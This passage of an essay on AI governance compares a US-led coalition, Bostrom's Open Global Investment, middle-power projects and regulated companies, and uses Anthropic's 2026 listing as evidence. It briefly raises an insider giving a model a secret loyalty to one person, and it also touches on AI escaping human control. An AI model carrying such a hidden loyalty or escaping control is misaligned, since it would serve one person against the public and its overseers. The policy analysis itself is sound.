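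Competing developers have the skill to spot a rival's misconduct and a reason to publicise it. Amazon, which builds its own models, found the flaw in Fable 5, and Anthropic used other models to argue that the flaw was minor. A single project would have no outside team of similar skill to check it and no other model for comparison. Someone inside could also more easily give the model a secret loyalty to one person, because fewer outsiders could detect it.

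Competing companies also have to sell good models cheaply, while a monopoly can keep its best models for itself. This argument has weakened since 2024, because Anthropic and OpenAI now hold back their strongest models even though they compete with each other.

A single project would probably also grow closer to the American government, because the president could give one developer more attention than each of five. The 2024 note accepts that a treaty could create checks on a single project. But these checks would be policies that the project could abandon once it was powerful enough, whereas a company that ignores its competitors loses customers.

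A coalition would also weaken the check that other countries provide. MacAskill and Hadshar think the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice. Its board would decide which values the AI followed, and if AI then improved itself very quickly, the project could gain an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. They think a private company is least likely to gain such power, because its government could watch it and take it over. A government with its own project would still face pressure from other countries, which could threaten war or withhold chipmaking machines until it shared the model. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would face much less of this pressure. The Netherlands, for instance, would give up its freedom to refuse ASML's machines to the Americans and get a minority vote in return. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer the coalition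 because they expect its members to restrain one another, so their case depends heavily on that restraint.

Secrecy would make it harder for parliaments and courts to check a joint project. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment* paper notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Truman, as vice president, did not learn of it until Roosevelt died. A joint AI project would need similar secrecy to protect its weights. Legal immunities like CERN's could also stop a citizen from suing it. Competing national projects would be secretive too, so secrecy is less an objection to joint projects in particular than to any project that governments run as a military secret.

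A few rich countries would also be deciding for everyone. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's proposal have about 9% of the world's people. MacAskill and Hadshar reply that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people gains eight orders of magnitude, while including all eight billion adds only about one or two more. But by that count, adding eight allies to a democratic American project gains only about a third of an order of magnitude, since it raises the number of people represented from about 340 million to 760 million. Representation therefore adds very little to the case for a coalition, which has to rest on the checks its members impose.

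Those checks may not protect people from their own governments. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped to found NATO, and Greece stayed in the alliance while colonels ruled it from 1967 to 1974. Allies do not usually give up a valuable defence partnership over how a member treats its own people. MacAskill's draft treaty includes a promise not to use AI for persecution, but enforcing it is a major decision, which the United States can block. A second reader who replied to MacAskill and Hadshar, under the name damc4, objected that elected governments have never had the chance to seize so much power so quickly, and that those in office might train the AI to serve themselves.

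### What the disagreement turns on

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The post *AI centralization and the one ring* deliberately argues only against centralisation, but it acknowledges that a single project may be the best option, because separate developers could find it harder to keep safety standards high. The 2024 note calls the question "very unclear".

How much risk of tyranny to accept depends a good deal on how likely AI is to escape human control. The 2024 note puts the chance of catastrophe from this at under 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% will value the ability to pause much more and may accept some risk of tyranny to get it.

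It also matters whether regulation could slow several companies down. The 2024 note considered this fairly feasible, but two years later the main national agreement between Washington and the companies was still voluntary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share prospectus as saying that the company will not slow down alone and that the whole industry would have to move together. This is some evidence that rivalry prevents pauses, but it also suggests that companies might accept a rule binding them all.

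China's response is the hardest to predict. Pooling Western compute could widen the West's lead over China and so allow more time for caution, but China might respond by pooling its own. A project that politicians had sold as a way to beat China would also be hard to stop at the crucial moment, however long its lead. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could push it into one. They add that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. They think an international monopoly would face some of the obstacles that defeated the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal, rejected by the Soviet Union, to put atomic energy under an international authority.

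Some people favour designing a single project well because they expect rising costs to produce one anyway. The 2024 note calls this doubtful because the market can support two developers as long as AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. Investors have since funded several companies, which supports the doubt.

The 2024 note also describes two possible compromises. A single project could do only the pre-training and safety testing, then share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Alternatively, the leading developer would have to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) of its best one. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, buyers would be at most about a year behind. Both rules would limit the leader's power without ending its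 lead, but they would also give several companies near-frontier weights, creating more places to steal them from. Belfield's partnership would instead absorb the remaining projects in its fourth phase.

### Open Global Investment

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, has proposed a way to spread ownership without setting up an international organisation. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, one or more companies build AGI under the laws of their home country, presumably the United States, and people and governments worldwide buy their shares. When he introduced a later version, he called the model "basically the status quo" and said he did not hold it with great conviction.

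In his example, a company has three classes of share that earn the same profit but carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the first class. Only citizens of countries that accepted a set of rules on responsible AI could buy the other two, and founders could hold some of the third. A single country might own up to 20%. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. To make seizure harder, the company could spread its data centres over several countries and let a group of governments shut them down by withholding regular signed messages, much like the chip renewals that Aarne and Petrie propose.

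Bostrom's main reason is that property laws are old and well tested, while a new treaty body would not be. Rich and powerful shareholders would have a personal interest in defending the company against seizure. Rival states could buy a stake instead of racing or resorting to sabotage. Nobody would need to ratify a treaty or find hundreds of billions in public money.

He answers the objection that only the rich can buy shares by comparing Gini coefficients, which run from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. An American government project would have a coefficient of 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake in it, because 95.8% of the world's population would have none.

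MacAskill's coalition does better on this measure than Bostrom's comparison suggests, because MacAskill reserves a tenth for non-members. Leaving out the 23 points of equity still for sale, the Gini coefficient for profits would be roughly 0.85 if every other country stayed in good standing and people shared their country's stake equally. Votes would be less equal, at about 0.94 if only the founders could vote.

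Bostrom concedes that the host would collect most of the tax, could still restrict sales abroad, and would probably face rival projects from countries that had invested. He also says a treaty organisation might seem more legitimate.

### What Anthropic's listing shows

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 was the closest thing yet to a test of this model. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the company sold shares at $83 each and expects to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and a concurrent private sale. Google bought about $10 billion of stock, and Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion.

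This supports Bostrom on money and speed. A frontier developer raised about 100 times as much in one sale as EFAI's founders have promised, without needing a treaty. Ordinary investors could also buy shares in the developer for the first time.

Anthropic's public offering did not spread control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. According to Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, the seven founders own a single special share through their own company, which gives them 50.1% of the votes. A foreign government that bought 1% of the ordinary shares would get roughly 0.5% of the votes and could never help outvote the founders. In MacAskill's project, New Zealand would hold less than 1% of the equity but would have one of the nine founding members' votes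 on major decisions.

If the rest of Anthropic's votes were spread as widely as the world's shareholdings, the Gini coefficient for its votes would still be about 0.95, close to Bostrom's figure for an American government project. His example allows founders to hold shares with extra votes, but he wanted both profits and votes spread widely.

Founder control could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of Anthropic's directors. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which will take over only once enough founders have left.

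The listing provides the least evidence about seizure, the danger that Bostrom's model most needs to prevent, because only a government can promise not to take a company over. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, count the Trump administration among the filing's main risks. Fortune (2026) had asked in June whether investors were taking account of a government willing to switch off Anthropic's main product overnight. Investors bought the shares anyway, so they presumably thought the company could survive another such order. They may not be able to prevent one, since Amazon's stake did not prevent the order in June.

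### Four designs against five dangers

The table rates how well four designs would protect against each danger. The first is MacAskill's coalition, including the founders' rule. The second is a middle-power competitor like Leicht's, which would run on American chips. The third is several companies under a regulator that could block releases and coordinate a slowdown, and the fourth is the same companies with shareholders worldwide. The ratings are judgements, and the last column shows how strong the evidence for them is.

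| Danger | US-led coalition | Middle-power competitor | Several regulated companies | Wide shareholding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leading state dominates the others | Some | Some | Poor | Poor so far | Strong |
| The developer abuses its position | Poor | Some | Some | Some | Moderate |
| A government uses the models against its citizens | Poor | Poor | Some | Some | Moderate |
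| Members exclude or coerce outsiders | Poor | Some | Some | Some, plus dividends for people with savings | Weak |
| Projects race one another | Good, except with China | Poor | Some | Some | Weak |

**The leading state.** The two company designs rate poorly because a company with more foreign shareholders would also have had to obey the June order. Those ratings are based on an actual event. A competitor would not restrain the United States, but it would give its members an alternative, as Britain's own bomb and Europe's Ariane rocket did. Its main weakness would be its reliance on American chips. The coalition's rating is more speculative. Intelsat's members won real concessions from the Americans after nine years, but Britain lost its place in the atomic project within three. MacAskill's safeguards are stronger than either had, but they depend on hardware that nobody has built.

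A joint project could concentrate power in its developer. COMSAT kept a management role in Intelsat until 1979, and an AI contractor would be harder to replace. The coalition would also have removed the rivals its members might turn to. With several companies, customers can leave and competitors can expose misconduct, as Amazon's researchers did. Outside shareholders add little further check while the founders can outvote them. A middle-power project would belong to its governments, which could also return to American suppliers if its managers misbehaved, although no such project exists to test this.

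**Citizens.** Private companies have the advantage that they can refuse a government's demands. In early 2026 Anthropic resisted some of the American military's demands, including uses such as weapons targeting, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* (2026). President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its technology, as the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports, and government lawyers argued in a federal court that the company was an "unacceptable risk to national security". The refusal was expensive, and the government could look for a more willing supplier, but the dispute took place in public and came before a judge. A laboratory owned by the same government would have had much less room to refuse. This is true of both the coalition and a middle-power project, though the middle powers' citizens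 could at least use models from elsewhere.

A coalition that controlled the best models, the chips and all AI-related trade could do the most harm to countries outside it, and its members could vote to withdraw whatever it had promised them. Companies sell to almost anyone who pays, and a middle-power project would give buyers a second supplier. These ratings are mostly extrapolated from how competition works in other industries, and they would be less reliable if every developer kept its strongest model for itself.

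Only the coalition would end the race among Western developers, but there is no evidence yet that a monopoly would use its lead to slow down. A middle-power project would add a competitor. Regulated companies might accept a common slowdown if their shareholders tolerated it. Bostrom's model with a single company would limit racing about as well as the coalition, but customers would lose the protection of competition.

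Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries share what they learn about keeping AI safe, a partial remedy for the race that would work with any of the four designs. Each country has a reason to share this because none gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, without sharing the weapons themselves.
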